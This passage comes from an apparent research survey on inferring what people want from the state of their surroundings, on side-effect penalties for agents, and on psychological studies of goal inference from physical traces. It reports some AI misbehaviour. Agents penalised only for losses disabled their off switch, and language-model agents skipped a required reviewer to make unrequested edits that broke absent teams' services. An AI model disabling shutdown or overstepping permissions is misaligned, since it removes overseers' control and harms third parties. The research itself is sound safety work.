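The result for running backward is the most informative. AverageFeatures scored more than twice as high as the full method and came much closer to the fully trained policy. The cheetah's state is much the same at every moment when it is running backward well, so a single state that includes the speed already describes the goal fairly completely, and simulating how the cheetah got there adds computation and error but little information.

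The pole is the only MuJoCo task in the table where simulating the past clearly beat the shortcut. That result only weakly supports the method, given the uneven runs and the expert data.

AverageFeatures also fails in the gridworlds, where the reason is easier to see. In the vase room, the feature is the number of broken vases, which is 0 in the observed state. The weight is therefore 0, and the robot walks through the vase. If the designer had counted intact vases instead, the weight would have been positive and the robot would have gone around. A method that simulates the past reaches the right conclusion with either feature, because it compares the observed room with the one an indifferent Alice would have left.

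AverageFeatures would wrongly give a positive weight to dust on a shelf, as if Alice had spread it there, and to whatever position a toy train happened to be in. The observer therefore has to simulate the past when a condition could have come about without anyone wanting it, or when the person wants to prevent something that is absent from the observed state. If the observer already knows that the state is a goal, copying its features may be enough.

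Later work in robotics supports the second half of this. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. An operator can give it a single target pose, a learned network converts the pose directly into the weights of a reward function, and the robot moves into the pose without further training. In simulation, its average joint error was about a third higher for poses from a collection of movements it had not trained on. The conversion resembles AverageFeatures, and it is reasonable here because the operator chose the pose on purpose. But a robot that entered Alice's kitchen and treated the room's current state as a target would preserve the dust along with the vase.

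None of the MuJoCo tasks included dust, a vase or any other object that the cheetah might have left alone, so the tests in large environments did not cover the kind of inference for which the past matters most. AIhub describes learning constraints such as "don't break the vase" as a promising use that the project did not pursue. The "human" and the "robot" in the tests were also the same simulated body, so the robot could adopt the behaviour it had inferred. A robot in a house could not copy Alice's movements so directly.

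### Work since Deep RLSP

The closest later method comes from cognitive science. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer someone's goal from one snapshot taken partway through a journey. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and threw away those that missed the observed position. On a seven-by-seven grid, this took more than 300,000 journeys for each possible goal. Chandra and colleagues start from the observed position and extend paths in both directions, so every path passes through it. They borrowed the technique from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light backwards from the camera because most rays from a lamp never reach the camera.

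The backward steps do not need to be perfectly realistic, because the method corrects for how it chose them. If it picks a previous position with probability 0.8, but the model of the person gives that move a probability of only 0.4, the path counts for half as much. The method also decides at random when to stop extending a path, and a similar correction accounts for the paths it cuts short. The observer therefore doesn't have to specify how long the person had been active, a requirement that was a weakness of the exact method. Deep RLSP has no comparable correction, so mistakes in its inverse models directly affect the weights.

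In the grid, the method's answers with ten samples per goal were close to its answers with 1,000. It did less well in a harder puzzle, in which someone had been spelling a word with six lettered blocks before being interrupted. Its error there was 0.36, compared with 0.99 for the older method, on a scale where 0 means two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 means they do not overlap. All of these domains were small, and the method had to check every possible goal in turn. It chose from a list of gems or words, whereas Deep RLSP has to find the weights of a reward function.

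The method in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, 2025) also trains a learner by reducing the gap between its features and an expert's. It works without recorded actions and can learn from a single demonstration, which makes it a more current comparison than GAIL. But it still needs a demonstration, which contains the sequence of states that Deep RLSP has to reconstruct.

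In *Time-Reversed Imaging*, Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026) reconstruct recent events from physical evidence that an ordinary camera misses. They recorded 100 scenes in which people sat on chairs, touched or moved objects, or left residues, and photographed the scenes afterwards in visible light, infrared and ultraviolet. From images taken 30 seconds after the event, the best of five general-purpose AI models identified the action, object and material correctly 78.3% of the time. The researchers also estimated how long ago the event happened by applying a simple cooling formula to the remaining heat, which gave 27, 56 and 114 seconds for actual delays of 30, 60 and 120. The system is useful for working out what someone did, but it does not infer why, and after two minutes the heat had almost gone.

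As of December 2026, no published system appears to infer a reward function by simulating the past in a real home, or in any environment much larger than those used in 2021. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the Deep RLSP code last changed in May 2021. Lindner and Shah wrote in the AIhub article that their simple learned models were unlikely to be enough for much larger environments or real robots, and hoped that better models of environment dynamics would help. Such models have since improved a great deal, but this method's results still date from 2021.

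### Reading preferences out of a trained agent

Better features might help as much as better models of the past. An autoencoder keeps the information it needs to reconstruct an image, which may have little to do with what people care about. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) looked for more useful features inside an agent that had to deal with someone else to earn its reward.

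The agent acted in a small simulated world where it could press a button to collect apples. If it took too many, a simulated human became angry and started taking them back. The agent could press another button to switch on an electric fence, but the fence reduced its reward, so the best strategy was to switch it on only when the human was about to become angry. The agent received only pictures of this world, and nobody told it that the human had moods.

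Wichers then trained a small network to predict whether the human was content, using the activity in the agent's last hidden layer and 50 labelled examples. Performance was measured as the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen content state above a randomly chosen discontented one, so guessing would give 0.5. The agent's internal activity gave 0.93, and its single most informative unit gave 0.88. A network trained on the raw picture reached 0.80. Features from an autoencoder gave only 0.60, even though its reconstructions were clear enough to count the apples. Deep RLSP gets its features in the same general way, so it may have the same problem.

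Wichers also trained agents that lost nothing when the human took apples. Their internal activity gave only 0.79, about the same as the raw picture, so training a network on this world was not enough to produce the advantage. The agent that did lose something when the human took apples learned to represent the human's mood because it needed to predict that mood.

Ngui and colleagues also found that the choice of features mattered. Only one model learned to avoid the laptop by using edits to the scene, and it had hand-built measurements of the distance and direction to each object. Networks that worked out these relations themselves learned to avoid too large an area, but they were better at learning to avoid the laptop only when the cup was open.

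In the apple world, one simple mood determined the agent's reward by design, and Wichers had to supply labels to find it. A real person has far more wishes, and an agent has a reason to represent only those that affect its own task. The agent in the experiment tracked the human's anger to switch on the fence in time, so it had learned something about what the human wanted but had no reason to provide it. Wichers proposed using the predictor as a new reward function and training the agent further, but left this for future work.

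## Penalising side effects as a substitute for knowing what others want

People have usually lived or worked in a place for some time before a robot arrives, so they have already arranged much of it to suit them. If so, most large changes a robot could make would leave somebody worse off, and a robot that changes little will respect many wishes it never worked out. It can leave the vase whole without knowing that Alice wants it whole. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) credits Shah and colleagues with the assumption that the world already suits people, and describes a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to the full list of things a designer would otherwise have to tell the robot to leave alone.

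An *impact penalty* is a cost that designers add to an agent's objective for changing the world, or for reducing what it can still do there. Most versions have the same form:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the present state, b is the *baseline* state it is compared with, d measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) prefer a penalty to a ban because a robot that was banned from making irreversible changes could not break eggs to make an omelette. A penalty can be large enough that the robot takes a slightly longer route around a vase, but small enough that it still breaks the eggs.

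### Measuring a change

Suppose a room contains a vase and a chair. In one move, the robot can either slide the chair between the left and right sides of the room or break the vase, which it cannot mend. The room therefore has four possible states. When the robot arrives, the vase is whole and the chair is on the left, and this state is the baseline. The robot can do its job either by moving the chair to the right or by breaking the vase.

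The simplest penalty counts the features that differ from the baseline. Each option changes one feature, so this penalty gives the robot no reason to prefer moving the chair. A designer could give the vase a larger weight, but would then have to know that vases matter more than chairs.

Another penalty measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline. It is 0 for moving the chair, which the robot can put back, and 1 for breaking the vase. Because 1 is the maximum, a robot that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

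Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* to solve this problem. It measures how many states the robot can no longer reach:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from state s to state x, and 0 if it cannot. The sum covers every state, and |S| is the number of states. The robot can reach all four states from the original room. It still can after moving the chair, so the penalty is 0. After breaking the vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. If the room had a second vase, the penalty would be 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both.

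*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the robot pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the robot could collect under auxiliary function i if it took action a now. The robot divides the penalty by the total it could collect after doing nothing, so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards does not matter, and then multiplies the result by λ.

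Suppose the three auxiliary goals are putting flowers in the vase, having the chair on the left, and making a mosaic from broken china. Each is worth 10 if the robot can achieve it at once, 9 if it needs an extra move, and 0 if it is impossible. In the untouched room they are worth 10, 10 and 9. Moving the chair lowers only the second value, by 1, so the penalty is 1/29, or about 0.03. Breaking the vase lowers the flowers from 10 to 0 and raises the mosaic from 9 to 10, so the penalty is 11/29, or about 0.38. The easier mosaic adds to the penalty because the formula counts gains as well as losses.

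Designers can also reward the robot for what it leaves possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give it a bonus for being able to do an unknown next task in the same place:

bonus(s) = β Σ_i F(i) γ^N_i(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, N_i(s) is the number of steps the robot would need to complete it, and γ is a number below 1 that makes slower tasks worth less. β sets the weight of the bonus. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and each of the four states equally likely to be the next goal, the bonus is 0.90 in the original room, 0.90 with the chair moved, and 0.48 with the vase broken.

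| Measure | Moving the chair | Breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 1 | 1 |
| Difficulty of returning to the baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0 | 0.50 |
| Attainable utility preservation | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Bonus for future tasks lost | 0 | 0.43 |

Two of the four future tasks require a broken vase. The robot still does better by keeping the vase whole, because it can always break it later. These measures protect the vase because breaking it removes options, regardless of what Alice thinks of vases.

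Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary goals could even be random. In their five gridworld tests, an ordinary agent got a crate permanently stuck in a corner and bumped into a person. With 30 randomly generated reward functions, the full method passed all five tests, and as few as five functions were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that being able to achieve one goal tends to go with being able to achieve others. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

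### Changed compared with what?

Comparing everything with the room as the robot found it works only if nothing else in the room moves. One common alternative is the *inaction baseline*, the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since it arrived. Another is the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state the world would have reached if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

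Turner and colleagues point out that each choice of baseline makes a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Using the starting state assumes that the world has already been arranged to suit them. Using the inaction baseline assumes that this process continues on the course it was on before the robot came. Using the stepwise version assumes that people and natural processes keep rearranging things in response to what the robot does.

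In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot penalised for changes from the world's starting state takes the dish off the belt. With this baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, while a robot with no penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, the robot left the sushi alone because the person would have eaten it anyway.

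Krakovna and colleagues expected the method that simulates the past to interfere in the same way, because it also relies on the state the robot finds, but it did not in the toy-train test.

The inaction baseline causes a different problem. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation. With the discounted form of relative reachability, the robot lifts the vase off, collects its reward and then puts it back on the belt to break. The stepwise baseline prevents this because the next comparison starts with the vase already off the belt.

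But a stepwise comparison can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the robot did nothing. Researchers therefore simulate the future with and without each action. Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is still not enough. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalises the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it.

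| Situation | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is about to eat the sushi | Takes it away | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| The robot has rescued a vase from the belt | Keeps it safe | Puts it back to break | Keeps it safe |
| An open door will let in the wind | Closes it | Closes it | Leaves it open |

For their future-task method, Krakovna and colleagues reused the inaction baseline as a filter. The robot gets no bonus for keeping a future task possible if that task would have become impossible anyway. The exact version of the method took the sushi in every episode without the filter and in none with it. With the filter, it also avoided every side effect in the worlds where the researchers could run it. The exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network approximation left an average of 1.04 side effects per episode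 there, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline either. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so a robot with a stepwise baseline isn't penalised for spilling it. With a side-effect penalty, the robot doesn't have to reconstruct Alice's past, but it does need a reliable forecast of what would happen if it did nothing.

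### Counting other people's prospects

All these penalties measure what the *robot* can still do, which may differ from what matters to Alice. A robot that can reach the top shelf loses nothing by putting her cups there. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead add other people's prospects to the robot's objective. On the last step of its task, the robot receives

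α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′)

where r₁ is its own reward and s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward somebody could expect to collect from that state onwards, and P(V) is the probability that it is the right one. The two "caring coefficients", α₁ and α₂, weigh the robot's interests against everyone else's.

In one experiment, two simulated workers each had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. When the first worker gave almost no weight to the second's reward, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second could not finish and scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first worker's score by one point, to −25, and raised the second's by 90, to −33, so the first worker returned it at any weight above 1/90. At weights above 1, it also let the second worker use the key first, which only swapped their scores.

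The objective can also make a robot help people, unlike a penalty. When several agents would want to play with a doll, the robot moved it closer to most of them. A version that considered only the worst case minimised the distance for the agent furthest away. A third version, which gave no credit for making anyone better off than at the start, left the doll where it was because moving it would have made things harder for one agent.

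The size of the coefficients matters as much as the formula. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crossed somebody's garden. With a coefficient of 0 for the garden's owner, the robot walked through it, and with 1 it went around. With 10 it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third person to take the longer path too.

This method needs a set of value functions that describes the people affected, with a probability for each. In its basic form, it doesn't require the robot to know who those people are, how many there are or what actions they can take. But the value functions already contain most of what inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to find out. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest observing the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but leave open how to obtain a realistic set. They also warn that people's rewards may not share a common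 scale, and that a robot may avoid finishing its task if finishing brings a penalty for what it has done to others.

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, fill the gap with a guess: other agents like and dislike the same things as the robot. Their robot first learns the value of situations to itself. It then imagines swapping places with another agent and uses its own value for the swapped scene as an estimate of the other's. The target for its training is

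β × (own value) + (1 − β) × (value after swapping places)

so β measures selfishness, and β = 1 gives an ordinary learner.

The researchers tested this with a robot and a cat that wandered at random around a small room. In a collision, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed cat left the room, and since the cat was the only danger, a selfish robot survived longer by harming it. Less selfish robots harmed fewer cats and learned more slowly, but they eventually found ways to survive without hurting the cat.

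The robot needed to know where the cat was, even when the cat was out of sight, but it did not need to know the cat's reward function. The guess that others share the robot's rewards is reasonable for collisions, which are bad for both, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether Alice wants her papers in a pile.

Another approach is to increase what a person can do. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trains an assistant to raise a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much the person's actions affect what happens next, so the assistant does not have to infer a goal. But giving one person more control can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in randomly generated five-by-five grids. An assistant trained to help the user left the bystander with less control than a randomly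 moving assistant did in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the trained assistant's objective and abilities.

The 96% came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. Inferring one person's goal well therefore does not protect anyone else. Yang and colleagues argue that reachability measures can miss this kind of harm, because a state may remain reachable even when the bystander's own actions no longer lead to it. They also trained the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's control in 52% of the layouts where the user-only assistant had reduced it, but the user collected less reward.

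### Stains, waste and welcome changes

The assumption that the world already suits people is only partly true, and a penalty does not distinguish the exceptions from everything else. If the vase in the small example is replaced with a stain on the carpet, which the robot can remove but not put back, the room again has four states, and removing the stain makes two of them unreachable. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5, the same as for breaking the vase. The robot therefore leaves the stain unless the designer's task reward for removing it outweighs the penalty.

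A model of Alice's past could distinguish the two cases, just as it distinguishes an intact vase from settled dust. The robot would still need to know whether Alice could have removed the stain, since she might have lacked the right cleaner. Penalties can be applied without this history. They protected the far-away vase, but in the hard battery test they stopped the robot from delivering the battery.

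Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a process that makes a small amount of toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising λ eventually shuts the plant down, and lowering it allows more toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage the controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

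A penalty that counts only losses would not discourage a robot from disabling its off switch, because a robot that does so keeps more options than one that lets people shut it down. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent using attainable utility preservation left the switch alone when it was penalised for every change, but disabled it when it was penalised only for losses. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference with the inaction baseline. They also note that penalising gains makes it harder for the agent to make desirable changes.

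Choosing λ is similarly difficult. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the robot does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the robot from doing nothing to doing damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

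Penalties still seem workable in larger worlds. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that a later version of attainable utility preservation worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated world, with a single auxiliary reward function derived from an autoencoder. Using only one function makes the penalty easier to calculate, but the robot still doesn't know whether Alice would miss the stain.

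### Favours that harm absent teams

Language-model agents that share a code repository can also harm people who are not there to object. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate programming tasks. One agent needed a change to a file that belonged to the other, and the rules required it to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer stopped responding, the file's owner often made the change itself, which the researchers call a favour. Nobody had told the owner to help, and each agent earned points only for its own task.

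Other teams, who took no part in the exchange, used the same files. In the "trap" tasks, the obvious edit broke one of their services, but a careful alternative would have met the need without harm. Across four models, 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks broke something, and undoing the favour repaired it. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude-Sonnet-5.5 to 75% for Gemini-3.7-Flash in one condition.

The researchers then tested a penalty on one model, GPT-6-Luna. Each condition had 200 trap tasks, in 20 sequences of ten. The penalty reduced the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks in which the owner did a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The harm percentages are therefore out of about 155 favours without the penalty and 141 with it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

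| Condition | Favours in 200 tasks | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report of failed tests and the files responsible | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Report that also identified the exact edit responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, while harmless ones became more common, for a net loss of 14 favours. Sometimes the owner found a safer way to help. In one task, it had widened a shared code from eight characters to ten for everybody, but under the penalty it added an optional width and kept eight as the default. In other tasks, the owner stopped helping, including one where its original favour had been safe. As a result, the agents who needed the changes completed fewer tasks.

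Unlike relative reachability, this penalty relied on tests that already specified what the absent teams needed. The prompt included a scoring rule under which everyone would lose ten points for each of those tests that failed, and a running record listed the agents' losses. The agents did not have to infer the teams' needs, and they lost no points for harmless changes, however large. The experiment is therefore closer to *Be Considerate* than to a general penalty on change, and it provides little evidence about how such a penalty would perform where nobody has written the tests. Because the agents received the scoring rule and the record together, the experiment also cannot establish which of the two changed their behaviour.

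Reports about earlier failures prevented harm about as well as the penalty did, and the agents did more favours. With the more precise report, they did only two more harmful favours than with the penalty, and 31 more harmless ones. These differences come from a single model, and the 200 tasks were not independent trials because tasks in the same sequence shared a memory.

A stricter rule, which forbade agents to make any change their own task did not need, eliminated favours in a separate test but left the agents who needed help unable to finish. When the reviewer was available throughout another small test, the agents also did no favours. Those who needed changes passed 93% of their hidden tests, compared with 54% when the reviewer was unavailable after the warm-up. The reviewer approved only changes that would not harm the absent teams, so the agents could get help without having to judge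 what those teams wanted.

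## How people infer goals from physical traces

An impact penalty lets a robot leave Alice's things alone without knowing what she wants, but people usually try to work out what others want. A parent who comes home to crumbs on the sofa and an open fridge will soon guess who was hungry. Psychologists' most successful model of how people do this closely resembles the method that Shah and colleagues designed for robots. Both methods take into account everything a person might have done and favour the goals that best explain the result.

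Jara-Ettinger and Schachner argue that people work out whether someone was present, what they did and why by combining their everyday knowledge of how objects behave and of how wishes and beliefs lead to actions. Actions connect the two kinds of knowledge because they come from wishes and leave marks on the world. Perception also provides some shortcuts. For example, when a whole cookie suddenly changes into a bitten one on a screen, people may see the change as gradual, as if they had watched the bite.

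### Detecting that someone was there

Most things in a room can be explained without reference to people, so an observer needs a reason to think a person was involved. Order is one such reason, even for infants. *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds saw a ball apparently turn a messy pile of blocks into neat columns. They looked longer when the ball had no eyes or other animal features, which suggests surprise. In another experiment, nine-month-olds associated a regular sequence of colours with a human hand but not with a mechanical one.

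Infants might simply have learned to associate order with people because they often see adults tidying up, or they might infer a person because nothing else could have produced the order. Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, tested these two explanations in adults, using a cartoon staircase on which each stair played a different note. A curtain hid the stairs while the notes played, and 60 people rated whether they had heard a billiard ball rolling down the stairs or a character called Fred, from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

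On one staircase, the notes became lower from top to bottom, so a rolling ball would play a descending scale. On the other, the notes were in scrambled order.

| Sound behind the curtain | Average rating, ordered stairs | Average rating, scrambled stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | +1.07 |
| Scrambled notes | +1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | +0.82 | +0.87 |

The same descending scale suggested the ball on the ordered stairs and Fred on the other staircase. On the ordered stairs, people even took scrambled notes as a sign of Fred, because a rolling ball could not have played them. A ball could not have played an ascending scale there either, but people were no more inclined to credit Fred with that scale than with the scrambled notes, so order had no additional effect of its own.

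Schachner and Kim excluded 24 people who could not remember which stairs played the highest and lowest notes, so the result applies to people who understood the staircase. Someone who did not know how it worked might well have credited Fred with every scale. Schachner and Kim suggest that people who don't fully understand natural selection see design in nature for the same reason.

Outside the laboratory, people aren't given two possible causes to choose between. *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) instead used a physics engine, the kind of software that makes objects fall realistically in video games, to estimate how likely a scene was to arise naturally. In the model, a less likely scene was stronger evidence that someone had been involved. The study found that people's judgements depended on how a scene could have come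 about as well as on how it looked. A stack of rocks in the middle of a wood, for example, is better evidence of a person than the same stack at the foot of a cliff.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that people are more likely to think an object was made in a factory, rather than by hand, when it is very perfect. They also report that people find block towers faster and more accurately when the towers have small, human-like errors than when the blocks line up perfectly. This effect happens so quickly that it may not involve any reasoning about people.

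Knowing a lot about objects and other animals may not be enough to recognise a trace. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators, but they do not infer that a python is hiding in a bush when they see its distinctive tracks. They also ignore a gazelle carcass in a tree, although leopards leave their prey there. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) report that this failure persists even after the monkeys have seen the predator and its traces together. They suggest that the monkeys may have difficulty combining physical and social knowledge.

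### Reconstructing a walk from cookie crumbs

Lopez-Brau and colleagues used pictures of rooms to test how people reconstruct events. Each room was a grid of seven by seven squares, with three possible goals in its corners, up to three doors and one pile of cookie crumbs. Some rooms had walls. Somebody had entered through a door, walked straight to one of the goals and dropped the crumbs on the way. The observer had to work out which door the person had used and which goal they had walked to.

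In their model, the probability of a door d and a goal g, given the scene s, is

p(d, g | s) ∝ p(s | d, g) p(d, g)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior p(d, g) treats all doors and goals as equally likely. The likelihood adds up every path t that the person might have taken:

p(s | d, g) = Σ_t p(s | t) p(t | d, g)

Here p(t | d, g) is the probability that someone going from that door to that goal would take path t. The walker is a Boltzmann-rational agent with very little randomness, so equally short paths are equally likely and detours are very unlikely. p(s | t) is the probability that someone taking path t would drop the crumbs where they are. The walker is equally likely to drop them at any point on the path, so this probability is 1/|t| if the path crosses the crumbs, where |t| is the length of the path, and 0 if it misses them.

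Suppose a room has one door and two goals, A and B, and every efficient path to either goal crosses the crumbs. A is four steps from the door and B is eight. The likelihood is then 1/4 for A and 1/8 for B, so

P(A | crumbs) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8) = 2/3

and B has the remaining third. Someone walking to B could have dropped the crumbs in twice as many places, so they were less likely to drop them in this particular one. If only half of the efficient paths to A crossed the crumbs, its likelihood would fall to 1/8 and the two goals would be equally probable. A third goal whose efficient paths all missed the crumbs would have almost no chance.

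The preference for the shorter path depends on the assumption that every visitor drops exactly one pile. If visitors had a 1% chance of dropping crumbs at each step, the longer walk would give them more chances, and the probabilities would be about 51% for A and 49% for B. The observer therefore needs to know how crumbs fall as well as how people walk. A robot making this inference gets that knowledge from the environment dynamics.

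#### Three experiments

In the first experiment, 40 people in the United States judged 23 of these rooms. They used sliders to rate how likely each goal was and, in rooms with more than one door, how likely each door was. The correlation between the model's predictions and their average judgements was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.95 for goals alone and 0.92 for doors. Lopez-Brau and colleagues fixed the model's settings before collecting any answers, so they did not adjust it to fit the answers. People were also uncertain about the same rooms for which the model's predictions were uncertain, which is harder to explain if they were picking the nearest corner.

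To test such shortcuts, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict people's choices of goal from the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the doors and goals. For each room, they trained it on people's answers for all the other rooms. Its predictions correlated with people's judgements at only 0.49, although it had learned from those people's answers and the reconstruction model had not. This rules out a simple rule based on distance, at least in rooms that the researchers designed to defeat such rules. A more sophisticated shortcut might do better.

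In the second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken through each of the same rooms. On average, the drawn paths were about 17,000 times as probable under the model as under a random walk. This is a weak test of the model, because participants could submit only paths that started at a door, crossed the crumbs and ended at a goal. Their paths were also less efficient than the model's.

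A better test compares the drawings with the judgements from the first experiment. Lopez-Brau and colleagues calculated the proportions of drawn paths that started at each door and ended at each goal, and these had a correlation of 0.89 with the first group's ratings. They conclude that each person sampled from the possible paths, choosing likelier ones more often. But each person drew only one path per room, so people might instead have drawn the path they thought most likely and disagreed about which path that was.

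The third experiment used 15 rooms with two piles of crumbs. Forty people judged whether one person or two had been there, and the correlation between their judgments and the reconstruction model's fell to 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91). A statistical model based on distances reached only 0.19. People differed most from the reconstruction model in rooms where the evidence moderately favoured one answer. To judge those rooms precisely, they would have had to weigh every path one person could have taken against every pair of paths two people could have taken. The same problem often arises in shared homes and offices, usually with more than two people.

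People probably do not calculate as much as the model, which sampled 1,000 combinations of door and goal and 1,000 paths. In *Multimodal inference through mental simulation*, Beller, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler reconstruction task, in which people saw or heard evidence of a ball falling through a box of obstacles and had to say which hole it came from. A model that mostly simulated the ball falling from the more promising holes accounted for people's answers and eye movements. The evidence in this task came from a ball rather than from a person's actions, but the eye movements are evidence of how people reached their answers, which a correlation between final judgements cannot provide.

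### Explaining why they did it

The crumbs can show that someone was walking to corner A, but not what they believed or why they wanted to go there. Open drawers can reveal more about a person's beliefs. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020) showed pairs of pictures to 35 children aged four to six. Each pair showed a dresser with different drawers open, and the children had to choose the picture that matched what someone had known. The person might have known exactly where an object was, known roughly, had no idea, or remembered partway through the search. In another version, the person had only been playing, not searching.

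A single open drawer could mean that someone knew where to look, while a row of open drawers followed by one much further away might mean that someone suddenly remembered. In *The Signature of All Things*, the pattern of children's answers resembled the predictions of a model that reconstructed the search.

Children can also reason about missing traces. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that children consider how hard it would have been to hide the evidence. Lopez-Brau and colleagues give the example of an upside-down cup full of rice, which will probably spill a few grains if somebody lifts it and puts it back. Someone could lift a cup covering a few large rocks without leaving a trace. A clean table is therefore evidence that nobody lifted the cup of rice, but it is almost no evidence about whether somebody lifted the cup of rocks.

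Similar reasoning helps people recognise a copied design. Suppose two children each build a toy railway track. If half of all children would build a straight track on their own, two straight tracks are only twice as likely if one child copied the other as if they worked independently. If only one child in fifty would build a particular pointless detour, two tracks with that detour are fifty times as likely if one child copied.

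Pesowski and colleagues (2020) found in *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts* that children reason in roughly this way. The 52 children aged seven to nine inferred copying from identical designs less often when the designs were efficient. The 160 children aged four and five inferred it less often when few designs were possible. As with opportunity, a choice is weak evidence when the person had few alternatives.

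Inferring a preference is harder when several people share a room. A toy on a high shelf may be one its owner rarely wants, or a favourite the owner is hiding from a sibling. In *Reading the room*, researchers showed children toys in high and low places, with or without other children who might want them, and asked what the owners preferred. The youngest children, aged four and five, failed to take both the location and the competitors into account. But in a second experiment, children of that age could predict where an owner would put a toy if they knew the owner's preferences. Six- and seven-year-olds succeeded at both tasks. Young children can therefore understand how preferences lead to actions without being able to infer a preference from the result.

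### People and machines as detectives

In *MARPLE*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared people with machines on household mysteries. Two simulated people each did a different chore in a gridworld home, and the observer had to decide which of them did a particular thing, such as switching on the laundry. Observers gradually saw more of what both had been doing, and the researchers measured how early each observer could identify the right person.

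One type of program learned from earlier recordings how each agent behaved, then simulated what both would do next. Another observer was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. The table shows how much of the recording each observer needed to reach 80% accuracy.

| Observer | Evidence given | Familiar homes | New homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | Pictures from the start | 48% | 48% |
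| Best simulation program | Pictures, sounds and a description of the agent's next step | 58% | 81% |
| Simulation from pictures alone | Pictures | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | Text descriptions of the latest two moments | 95% | 95% |

The people did best, although only two took part. The comparison was unfair to GPT-4, which never received the earlier part of the recording that the people had watched. The best simulation program had information that the people lacked, including a sentence describing what each agent was about to do. It still did poorly in new homes because it predicted the agents' behaviour less accurately there.

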